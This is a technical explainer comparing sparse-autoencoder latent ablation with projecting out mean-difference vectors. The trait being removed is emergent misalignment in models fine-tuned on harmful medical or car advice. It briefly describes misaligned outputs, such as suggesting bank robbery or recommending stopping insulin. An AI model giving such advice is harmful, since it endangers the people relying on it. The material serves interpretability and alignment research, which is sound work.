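# Sparse-autoencoder latents and mean-difference vectors as targets for removing a fine-tuned trait

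## Testing where a fine-tuned trait is represented

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of examples. It can teach the model a task, and it can also give the model a trait, which is a behavioural disposition that shows across many prompts, such as giving harmful advice. Interpretability researchers want to know where such a trait is represented in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A common test is ablation, in which they remove a component of the activations and check whether the behaviour goes away.

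The test requires a specific target to remove, either a mean-difference vector or one or more latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A mean-difference vector is the average activation on examples that show the trait minus the average on examples that do not. An SAE is a separate network that breaks activations down into entries from a large learned dictionary. The vector and the latents do not always represent the same thing.

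### A model that gives bad medical advice

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and bad advice turned out to cause it at least as effectively. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice, and the model then suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Incorrect health advice caused a similar degree of misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on harmful answers to medical questions. They then asked it 168 questions from outside the training domain, eight times each, and 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%)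 were misaligned.

A model organism is a model that researchers fine-tune to have a chosen trait so that they can test methods on it. It is useful because they know the trait is there, know which data caused it, and still have the original model for comparison.

A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and scores it from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score clears a threshold. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, sets this threshold at 50; Haseeb and Tahir set it at 70. In the coherence prompt of *Conditional misalignment* (2026), 0 means text that is not valid English, 50 means a rambling answer, and 100 means an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. This scale does not measure correctness, so a fluent recommendation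 to stop taking insulin could score 100.

The coherence floor keeps gibberish from counting as harm. But if an ablation wrecks the model's English, the misalignment rate also falls, because few answers clear the floor. Nadaf saw the same effect when pushing a model very hard towards misalignment. The measured rate fell, although 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned. A misalignment rate is therefore hard to interpret without the coherence figure.

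The score is rough in other ways. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment values, so the cut-off at 30 mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging over the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. The result also depends on the choice of questions. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model scored 26.8% on the large set but 38.9% on a set of nine prompts. Zero is not the obvious baseline either. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers met the definition after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences alone. If an ablation brings the medical model down from 27% to 5%, the remaining 5% may therefore not reflect the trait at all.

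### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part processes each token on its own. In the 14-billion-parameter model Nadaf studied, the stream is 5,120 numbers wide and passes through 48 layers. Because the layers pass information through this one vector, it is a convenient place to intervene. Anything a researcher removes at one layer is missing from the input to the next, and stays missing unless a later layer writes it back.

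A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in that space, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how much of the activation lies along it. Researchers hypothesize that the model represents at least some properties as directions, so that $h \cdot v$ for the right $v$ would be high when the medical model is about to produce a reckless answer. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

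Ablating a direction means removing the activation's component along it, by one of several formulas, while the model generates its answer. The practice became common through 2024 work on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Steering instead adds a positive or negative multiple of the direction, which can produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a component is necessary for a behaviour on the prompts tested, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in some context. Steering along a direction can produce the trait even if the medical model does not use that direction without steering.

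### What a fall shows, and what a null result shows

Suppose that ablating $v$ in the medical model cuts the misaligned share from 27% to 5%, that its answers stay coherent, and that ablating a random direction has no effect. Then the behaviour on those questions depended on the component along $v$, which is a weaker claim than "$v$ is where the trait is represented". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) class such a result as the effect of one chosen intervention, which does not yet establish a unique location. The result also leaves open what $v$ encodes. It may be something like sounding like a confident adviser, which the model needs for bad advice and for much else.

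Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether editing attention heads, the small units that make up the attention part of a layer, can show where truthfulness is represented. A standard method picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 heads, and optimised edits at those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did. However, optimised edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, and of 24 single heads tried at random, five were each enough on their own. The edits added something new to the model and deleted nothing, so the result applies more directly to steering than to ablation, where there is less freedom to create a new solution. Even so, success at one location is weak evidence that a trait is represented there until the same test has been run at other locations.

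If the ablation leaves the misaligned share unchanged, the ablated direction may still have carried the trait, because the activation may represent it more than once. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates this with an activation that stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. If the rest of the model reads the second coordinate, its behaviour stays the same, even though the deleted coordinate carried $y$. If it reads the first, the behaviour collapses, even though $y$ is still fully present in the activation. Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small sequence models on tasks such as tracking brackets. After he deleted the direction that a linear classifier had used to read off the answer, a freshly fitted classifier recovered the original accuracy. The models' full dependence on this information appeared only when he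 kept deleting directions until no linear classifier could beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. Those are toy tasks, and a trait in a chat model may be less redundant, but a null result cannot rule out redundancy.

Other parts of the network can also make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documented attention layers whose effect grew when the experimenters knocked out another one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that removing a signal releases opposition that was already there, rather than switching something on. On a true-or-false task in four chat models, they found that 52 of the 81 directions they examined were coupled to the main signal with the opposite sign. On either account, the behaviour falls by less than the removed part contributed.

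Removing directions can also eliminate only part of a trait. Nadaf removed a small set of directions from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, which reduced misalignment by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Removing random directions had no such effect. The remaining misalignment may depend on a different pathway, or the ablation may have been too weak. Nadaf's measurement does not distinguish between these explanations.

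### Two kinds of mean difference

The medical model misbehaves in only some of its answers, so it can supply both sides of a contrast by itself. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer that the medical model had written. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and then averaged the differences:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h^{\,\text{mis}}_{i,l} - \bar h^{\,\text{al}}_{i,l}\right), \qquad N = 50$$

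This vector is a difference between responses to the same question. Steering the model along it at layer 23 raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 in 20 to 17 in 20, so the vector is at least somewhat related to the trait. But the responses in each pair share only the question. An answer that recommends bleach also differs in vocabulary and tone from one that recommends a doctor, and Haseeb and Tahir warn that their vector may encode such differences in content or style.

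Response length is another possible confound, and it is easy to miss. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that about 40 good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model, then noticed that the good answers in their training data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared. This was a training experiment, but the same kind of confound can affect a mean-difference vector just as easily.

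A between-model difference holds the text fixed and changes the model. Researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on identical text and subtract one set of activations from the other:

$$\delta_{l,j} = h^{\text{ft}}_{l,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{l,j}$$

where $j$ is the position of the token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied this to 33 organisms, models trained on bad medical advice among them, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens over 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Yet for a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "options". This vector, then, picks up the subject of the training data along with whatever trait came out of it.

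The two forms of mean-difference vector can point in different directions. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same shift $s$ to every activation. The shift appears in both averages of the between-response difference and cancels, but it remains in full in the between-model difference. Now suppose the original model's activations already differed between reckless and careful text, and fine-tuning left that distinction unchanged. The distinction then appears in the between-response difference but cancels in the between-model difference. The better target therefore depends on whether the trait is a constant shift that makes the medical model a little more reckless all the time or something active in only some answers.

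Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared two directions for refusal, using three base models and their chat-trained versions. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts inside the chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the main direction of change between the base and chat models. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts raised the similarity to between 0.50 and 0.86, so a good part of the difference between the directions came from a shift common to all inputs. Chat training changes a model far more than fine-tuning on a few thousand bad medical answers does, so the figures could be quite different for a narrowly fine-tuned model.

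### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Training an SAE doesn't require choosing a trait first. SAEs assume that a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works if only a few concepts are active at any one token. If that is right, it should be possible to learn the directions from the activations alone and to reconstruct each activation from a few of them.

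Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple version. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $c$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $M$ and $b$ are learned, and the vectors $f_i$ are the dictionary. Training minimises

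$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the summed size of the code's entries, which drives most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Each dictionary vector $f_i$ has length 1, since otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by using small code entries and large dictionary vectors. The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

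A latent is one entry of this dictionary. It has an activation strength $c_i$ at each token and a decoder direction $f_i$, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers guess its meaning from the text on which it is active, and they may find one concept divided among several latents. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues studied responds to apostrophes, and ablating it mainly makes the model less likely to write an "s" next. Dictionaries have since grown very large, and the one that Wang and colleagues trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents. They call one of these the "toxic persona" latent and could use it to increase or decrease misalignment.

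### Labelled examples or a learned dictionary

A mean-difference vector is computed from labelled examples with and without the trait. By construction it separates the two sets on average, and it depends on every labelling decision, from the judge's threshold to the choice of questions. A latent comes from a dictionary learned without those labels. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on text from GPT-4o's pre-training, so the quirks of a bad-advice dataset did not affect its directions. However, the dictionary may not contain the trait. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from a few latents, and Joshi and colleagues point out that this yields a sparse description of activations, without proof that it is the only one or that its entries are the model's own concepts.

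Sparse-autoencoder pipelines do use labels later, to choose among directions that already exist, whereas a mean difference uses them to determine the direction itself. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their average activation on questions chosen to bring out misalignment rose after fine-tuning, then kept the ten that gave the strongest control over judged behaviour when used for steering. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) selects latents in much the same way.

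If ablating the mean-difference vector removes nearly all of the medical model's misalignment, and ablating the best latents removes only about half, the misalignment rate is consistent with two explanations. The dictionary may have missed part of the trait, or ablating the vector may have removed the trait along with much else, some of which the model needed in order to give bad advice.

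## How each kind of removal works

The two kinds of removal could produce different results simply because they subtract different amounts from the activation. Ablating a mean-difference vector removes the activation's entire component along that direction, whatever produced it. Ablating a latent subtracts only the contribution that the SAE's encoder computed for that latent at that token, which may be much smaller, or zero.

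### Projecting out a direction

To ablate a mean-difference vector, researchers first divide it by its own length to get a unit vector $v$. Multiplying $v$ by the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives the part of the activation that lies along $v$, and projection subtracts it:

$$h' = h - v(v \cdot h)$$

Since $v \cdot v = 1$, the new activation has $v \cdot h' = v \cdot h - v \cdot h = 0$, and the component perpendicular to $v$ is unchanged. Neither the length nor the sign of the original mean difference affects the result, because $v$ has unit length and replacing $v$ with $-v$ gives the same formula. On tokens where the activation points away from the trait, projection therefore moves it towards the trait.

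Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this formula in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper that made ablation common. They subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, then projected the resulting direction out at every token and in every layer, both at the start of the layer and between its attention and MLP parts, so that no later layer could write it back. They also showed that permanently replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - vv^\top W$ has exactly the same effect. This edit prevents every part of the model from writing along $v$.

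Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, applied the same procedure to capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects to it. Projecting out a mean-difference vector at three points in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the capitulation rate by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. As a control, they projected out a direction in a smaller model, where it had failed their validation test, and found no clear effect. This control is fairly weak because its 95% interval, from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, includes the 4.8-point fall found in the larger model.

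### Subtracting a latent's contribution

An SAE expresses the activation as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + e$$

Here $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the strength and decoder direction of latent $i$ (written $c_i$ and $f_i$ earlier), and $b$ is a constant that many decoders add. The equation is exact at every token because it includes the reconstruction error $e$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this decomposition to treat both latents and errors as parts of the model's computation.

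Ablating latent $k$ sets its strength to zero and leaves every other term alone:

$$h' = h - z_k d_k$$

In practice researchers often get there by a longer route. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, encoded the original activation, set the chosen latents to zero, decoded what was left, added the original reconstruction error, and put the result back into the model. Writing out the last two steps for a single latent gives

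$$\Big(\sum_{i \neq k} z_i d_i + b\Big) + e = h - z_k d_k$$

so the two routes agree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the same steps. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, take the short route and subtract $\sum z_i d_i$ over a chosen set of latents. Either way a poor SAE does no extra damage, because whatever it failed to reconstruct is still in the activation.

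This kind of ablation can have large effects. In one task, Hoang and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, learn from examples in the prompt which label goes with which trigger words. On questions the model had answered correctly, ablating nine latents at the final token of the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other latents of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. However, the experiment tested a task with single-token answers rather than a trait.

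Unlike projection, the subtraction depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives latent $k$ a strength of zero at some token, the ablation does nothing there, even if the activation has a large component along $d_k$. The encoder is also nonlinear, so the kind of weight edit that Arditi and colleagues used cannot reproduce latent ablation.

### Splitting the trait signal into parts

If $v$ is the normalised mean-difference vector, then $v \cdot h$ is the trait signal at a token, at least to the extent that the vector tracks the trait. Taking the dot product of $v$ with both sides of the SAE's equation shows where that signal comes from:

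$$v \cdot h = \sum_i z_i (v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot b + v \cdot e$$

Suppose a researcher has chosen latent $k$ as the trait latent. Separating its term from the others gives

$$v \cdot h = \underbrace{z_k (v \cdot d_k)}_{\text{chosen latent}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq k} z_i (v \cdot d_i)}_{\text{other latents}} + \underbrace{v \cdot b}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{v \cdot e}_{\text{error}}$$

Projection removes all four terms together, while latent ablation removes only the chosen latent's term. The other three may include parts of the trait that the SAE divided among several latents or did not reconstruct.

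The bias is the same at every token, so it cannot help to distinguish a reckless answer from a careful one. It drops out if we average the equation over trait-showing answers and subtract the average over trait-free answers. Let $m$ be the mean-difference vector before normalisation, so that $v \cdot m$ is its length, and write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two averages. Then

$$\lVert m \rVert = \sum_i \Delta \bar z_i \,(v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot \Delta \bar e$$

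A researcher can compute every term of this sum before ablating anything and see what share of the mean difference the chosen latent accounts for.

Each latent's term is a product, so it is nonzero only if the latent's direction overlaps with $v$ and its strength is nonzero. Tiwari and colleagues used an approximate version of the identity, without the bias and the error, to study a direction that separates true from false statements. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Ablating the 16 latents whose decoder directions overlapped most with that direction flipped 6.1% of the answers, compared with 17.6% for 16 latents chosen by a method that also took activation strength into account.

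The identity describes the activation, but the model's behaviour may not change in proportion. Removing 60% of $v \cdot h$ could remove all of the medical model's bad advice or none of it, depending on how later layers use the signal. Latent ablation also removes the part of $z_k d_k$ perpendicular to $v$, and the behaviour may depend on that part too.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and $v = (1, 0)$, so the first coordinate is the trait signal. At one token the activation is $h = (5, 2)$. Latent A has decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 3. Latent B has decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and strength 2. The bias is zero and the error is $(0.8, 0.4)$.

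| Part of the activation | Vector | Amount along $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Latent B | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 |
| Reconstruction error | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Total | (5, 2) | 5 |

Projecting out $v$ gives $(0, 2)$. Ablating latent A gives $(5, 2) - 3 \times (1, 0) = (2, 2)$, which leaves 2 of the original 5 units of trait signal, 1.2 from latent B and 0.8 from the error. Latent A points in exactly the same direction as $v$, so the results differ only because projection removes all 5 units along that direction and ablation removes 3.

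Whether the gap matters depends on how the rest of the model responds to the trait signal. If the medical model gives reckless advice whenever the signal is above 3, both ablations stop it, but if the threshold is 1, only the projection does. In the second case, a researcher might conclude that latent A has little to do with the trait, even though it carries more of the signal than everything else combined.

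At a second token, latent B and the error are the same as before but latent A is inactive, so the activation is $(1.2, 1.6) + (0.8, 0.4) = (2, 2)$. Ablating latent A changes nothing here, but projection still turns $(2, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$. If latent A is active at only a few tokens in a long answer, ablating it changes only those tokens, while projection changes nearly every token.

Latent B, which contributes the leftover 1.2, may be a second piece of the trait that ablating A missed. Or it may represent something else, such as medical vocabulary, and merely overlap with $v$, in which case the projection has damaged it by cutting its contribution from $(1.2, 1.6)$ to $(0, 1.6)$. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

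### Running the model on the reconstruction alone

In some experiments, the model receives the edited reconstruction without the error added back. In the example, the unedited reconstruction is $(4.2, 1.6)$, and removing latent A leaves $(1.2, 1.6)$. This differs from the original activation by a loss of $(3.8, 0.4)$, of which $(3, 0)$ comes from removing latent A and $(0.8, 0.4)$ from discarding the error. If the behaviour changes, either could be responsible. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted the small model they studied.

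A fair baseline for this variant is the model running on the unedited reconstruction, because the two runs then differ by exactly $(3, 0)$. Hoang and colleagues used this baseline in a separate experiment, in which they removed one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's scores for possible next tokens. They point out that comparing the edited reconstruction with the original activation would have mixed the effect of removing the latent with the effect of replacing the activation by its reconstruction.

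With this baseline, the model under study is no longer quite the original one, and reconstruction can itself remove the trait. Suppose the medical model gives reckless advice when an activation exceeds 4.5. The original activation is 5 but the reconstruction is 4.2, so the trait is gone before anyone ablates a latent. Ablating latent A would then appear to make no difference. Anyone using this variant should therefore also report the misalignment rate on the unedited reconstruction.

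Removing a latent always shifts the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that shift into different outputs depending on the context. In the same experiment, only three of the 239 latents that Hoang and colleagues had selected for tasks defined in the prompt pushed the model's output scores in one consistent direction. Latents for a trait might behave more consistently, since a trait does not require the model to copy a different word each time, but the experiment did not test this.

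### Projecting out a decoder direction

It is also possible to take the direction from the SAE and the operation from the mean-difference method:

$$h' = h - d_k (d_k \cdot h)$$

Projecting out a latent's direction ignores the encoder. For latent A in the example, it gives $(0, 2)$, the same as projecting out $v$, because the two directions coincide. Latent B has a strength of 2, but $d_B \cdot h = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4.6$. Of the remaining 2.6, 1.8 comes from latent A, whose direction overlaps with latent B's, and 0.8 comes from the error. Ablating latent B therefore gives $(3.8, 0.4)$, whereas projecting out its direction gives $(2.24, -1.68)$.

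Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used this variant to rank the latents of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They considered the effect of returning the activation's component along a decoder direction to its average over many prompts. There were about two million latents, too many to ablate one by one, so they estimated the effects from gradients (a method known as attribution) and then checked the top latents by steering. Their results therefore don't directly show what either form of ablation would do.

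The variant is useful as a diagnostic. If projecting out a latent's decoder direction removes the trait but subtracting the latent's contribution does not, the SAE has found a relevant direction, but its encoder captures only part of the activation along it. If neither works but projecting out $v$ does, the latent's decoder direction is more likely the problem.

Projecting out several decoder directions needs some care, because they are rarely perpendicular. Suppose a researcher projects $v$ out of $(5, 2)$ and then projects out latent B's direction. The first step gives $(0, 2)$ and the second gives $(-0.96, 0.72)$, which has a component along $v$ again. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that removes all the directions at once. With the directions as the rows of a matrix $V$,

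$$h' = \left(I - V^\top (V V^\top)^{\dagger} V\right) h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also works when some directions are redundant. In the two-dimensional example this gives $(0, 0)$, since two different directions already span the whole plane. Subtracting the contributions of latents A and B instead leaves $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is the error. Latent contributions simply add up, so their order doesn't matter.

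### Zero or the average

All of these operations set something to zero, and zero does not mean the same thing in each case. A latent has a strength of zero whenever it is inactive, which for most latents is most of the time. The component along a mean-difference vector has no such natural resting point. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that typical activations are often far from the origin, so a component of zero need not mean that the behaviour is absent. They reset the component to its average on examples without the behaviour, $\mu$:

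$$h' = h - v(v \cdot h) + v(v \cdot \mu)$$

In a chat model built on a recurrent network, setting the component along the refusal direction to zero made the model produce strings of numbers and symbols, while resetting that component to the average gave coherent text.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B. It averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on ordinary ones. Projection sets this similarity to zero, which is about halfway between the two averages, so it moved activations on ordinary prompts roughly halfway towards those on harmful ones. It changed 44% of the answers to ordinary prompts.

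But resetting to the average can preserve fewer ordinary answers than projecting to zero. Dang and Ngo also removed from $v$ the part it shared with the average ordinary activation, then projected out only the rest. On the four models where that overlap was largest, this preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more of the ordinary answers than projecting to zero, and 39 to 46 points more than resetting to the average. These figures are for the last layer, where activations feed directly into the choice of the next token, and may not hold for the middle layers, where researchers usually look for traits.

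Latents have a mean version too. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write it as a replacement of the latent's strength by a reference value $r_k$:

$$h' = h - (z_k - r_k)\, d_k$$

If $r_k$ is above zero, this edit also adds some of the latent's direction at tokens where the latent is inactive. Suppose latent A averages 0.5 on trait-free answers. Mean ablation then changes the second token in the example from $(2, 2)$ to $(2.5, 2)$, which raises its trait signal slightly.

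The choice of examples to average over matters as much as the formula. Averaging over the medical model's misaligned answers would keep the trait signal at about its misaligned level, and the ablation would appear to fail. If the trait is a constant shift, the fine-tuned model's average includes that shift even on harmless text, so resetting to this average leaves it in place. The reset has to use the original model's average instead. Projection to zero also removes the shift, but it removes any component the original model had along $v$ as well.

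### Matching layers and tokens

A typical projection experiment acts on every layer, while a typical latent ablation acts only on the one layer that has a trained SAE. If projection removes more of the trait, the reason may simply be that it is applied at dozens of layers. After a latent ablation at layer 20, layer 21 can write the same information back from an earlier token or from another part of the activation. Projection at every layer prevents this, at least along $v$.

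The choice of layers also affects what the experiment can show. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) removes each layer's own direction in a separate run, to find where the behaviour depends on it, and also tests removal at layers 8 to 15 together. Arditi and colleagues removed one layer's direction from every layer, which tests whether the behaviour persists when that direction is missing throughout the model. To compare a mean-difference vector with a latent, a researcher should compute the vector at the SAE's layer and project it out only there. Projecting it out at every layer is a useful additional test, but it isn't comparable to ablating a latent at a single layer.

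The token positions at which the ablation is applied vary just as much. In the audio work, the direction comes from one token position but is ablated at every token. Hoang and colleagues ablated latents only at the final prompt token, while Guo and colleagues ablated at every token except the first. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, Guo and colleagues found that a linear predictor using only the final token missed the estimated effect on the answer of about a third of the latents they had selected. Almost all of these latents were never active at that token, so ablating them there would have done nothing. For the medical model, the ablation could cover the user's question, the model's answer, or both. A latent that is active only while the model processes the question could shape the whole answer, and an ablation limited to the answer would miss it.

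Aamir and Bin Adil found that two programs for running the same model produced different text even without ablation, often enough to distort the measurement of a small effect, so they ran the ablated and unablated versions on the same program. Their ablation also changed some of the model's initial answers, before the user had objected, so they compared only questions that both versions had first answered correctly.

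When both methods use the same layer, tokens and reset value, the identity for $v \cdot h$ accounts exactly for the difference in trait signal at that layer. Otherwise, a difference in any of these settings could cause a gap between the two misalignment rates.

### Why negative steering is not ablation

Negative steering subtracts a fixed multiple of a direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The amount $\alpha$ is the same at every token, however much of the direction the activation contains. With $\alpha = 5$, this method acts differently on the two example tokens than any of the ablations does. The resets in the table use assumed averages on trait-free answers of 1.5 for the component along $v$ and, as before, 0.5 for latent A.

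| Operation | Token with A active, (5, 2) | Token with A inactive, (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Project out $v$, to zero | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Project out $v$, to the average | (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Ablate A, to zero | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ablate A, to the average | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |
| Ablate A and discard the error | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Steer by $-5v$ | (0, 2) | (−3, 2) |

The original tokens differ only in whether latent A is active. Every ablation in the table erases that difference, but steering preserves it. Steering subtracts 5 from both trait signals, which changes them from 5 and 2 to 0 and −3. They are still 3 apart, so the activations still contain all the information about latent A. The second token now has a negative trait signal, which neither token had before.

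Adding $-v$ can suppress a trait that the model does not represent along $v$. If $-v$ corresponds to caution, adding enough of it may make the medical model careful regardless of where its recklessness came from. The reckless behaviour would disappear, but this would show only that added caution can override it.

Steering strengths are often large. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) steered with latents at plus and minus twice each latent's peak activation, at every token. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a latent's direction at every step of a reasoning model's output. The model then checked answers from several perspectives 9 times per response instead of 13, but its responses were also 14% shorter, which may explain some of the reduction.

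Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested both ablation (setting a latent to zero) and setting the same latent to a large negative value. The latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and it was active on a multiple-choice question about bacteria in bats that the model answered correctly. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to between −18 and −20 wherever it was active made the model choose a particular wrong answer with the same confidence. These values were far outside the latent's normal range, since its highest activation in their data was 10.88.

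They then checked whether the direction mattered by pushing activations along the decoder directions of random latents wherever the chosen latents were active. In one model, this removed much less of the targeted knowledge. In the other, random directions worked about as well as the chosen ones, so the effect may have come from a large disturbance at the right tokens rather than from what the latents represent.

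The steering results for the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o also don't show how much of the trait would disappear if that latent's own contribution were set to zero.

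## The case for mean-difference vectors

Supporters argue that the main advantage of a mean-difference vector is that it is built directly from the trait. A researcher who uses an SAE must instead rely on some of its latents matching the trait.

The vector is also cheap and easy to obtain. It works on any model whose activations are accessible, while a latent requires an SAE for that model and layer. No SAEs existed for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, so Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used ones trained on the base model. They used 144 labelled examples per concept, each costing less than $0.00006, so the data for one vector cost less than a cent.

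### What the average collects

The SAE's equation splits the length of the mean difference into contributions from the latents and the error. The whole vector splits in the same way:

$$m = \sum_i \Delta \bar z_i\, d_i + \Delta \bar e$$

The left side, $m$, depends only on the model and the labelled answers, so it combines the trait signal regardless of how an SAE would divide it. If one dictionary represents recklessness with a single latent and a larger one spreads it over forty, the terms on the right change completely but $m$ stays the same. The vector also includes whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

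Projection removes that difference exactly. Since $m = \lVert m \rVert v$, the two averages differ after projection by $m - v(v \cdot m) = 0$. This limits what a linear classifier can still learn. Let $y$ be 1 for trait-showing answers and 0 for the others, and let $p$ be the fraction that show the trait. The weights of a least-squares classifier depend on the covariance between activation and label, which is

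$$\text{Cov}(h, y) = p(1-p)\,m$$

After projection the covariance is zero, so the best such classifier gives every answer the same score. In Jiang's experiments, by contrast, deleting a fitted classifier's direction left enough information for a new classifier to recover the original accuracy. A classifier's direction generally differs from $m$ because fitting also depends on how activations vary within each set, so deleting that direction can leave a difference between the two averages.

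However, the guarantee covers only the layer and the examples the researcher used. If $h$ is an average over a whole answer, individual tokens may still carry the trait. A later layer may also use information that doesn't appear in averages. For example, reckless answers might lie far to both sides of some axis while careful answers lie near the middle. And $m$ still mixes the trait with other average differences, such as tone or length.

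### One direction in several fine-tunes

The best-known result in favour of these vectors comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. According to Nadaf, they took the mean-difference vector at layer 24 of a misaligned model and removed it at every layer, which cut the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it at layer 24 alone reduced the share to 4%, which is still a large reduction and is the fairer comparison with ablating a latent.

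The same vector also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other models fine-tuned on different data. When Soligo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each fine-tune, the cosine similarities between these vectors were above 0.8 in all but four layers. This similarity would be surprising if the vectors mostly captured quirks of their training sets.

However, all of these models had the same parent. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that Soligo and colleagues extracted the vector from one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and ablated it only from that fine-tune and two others. The fine-tunes were also low-rank adaptations (LoRA), in which training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Models that start from the same weights and change only slightly may well end up with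 similar directions, so the result does not establish that unrelated models would too.

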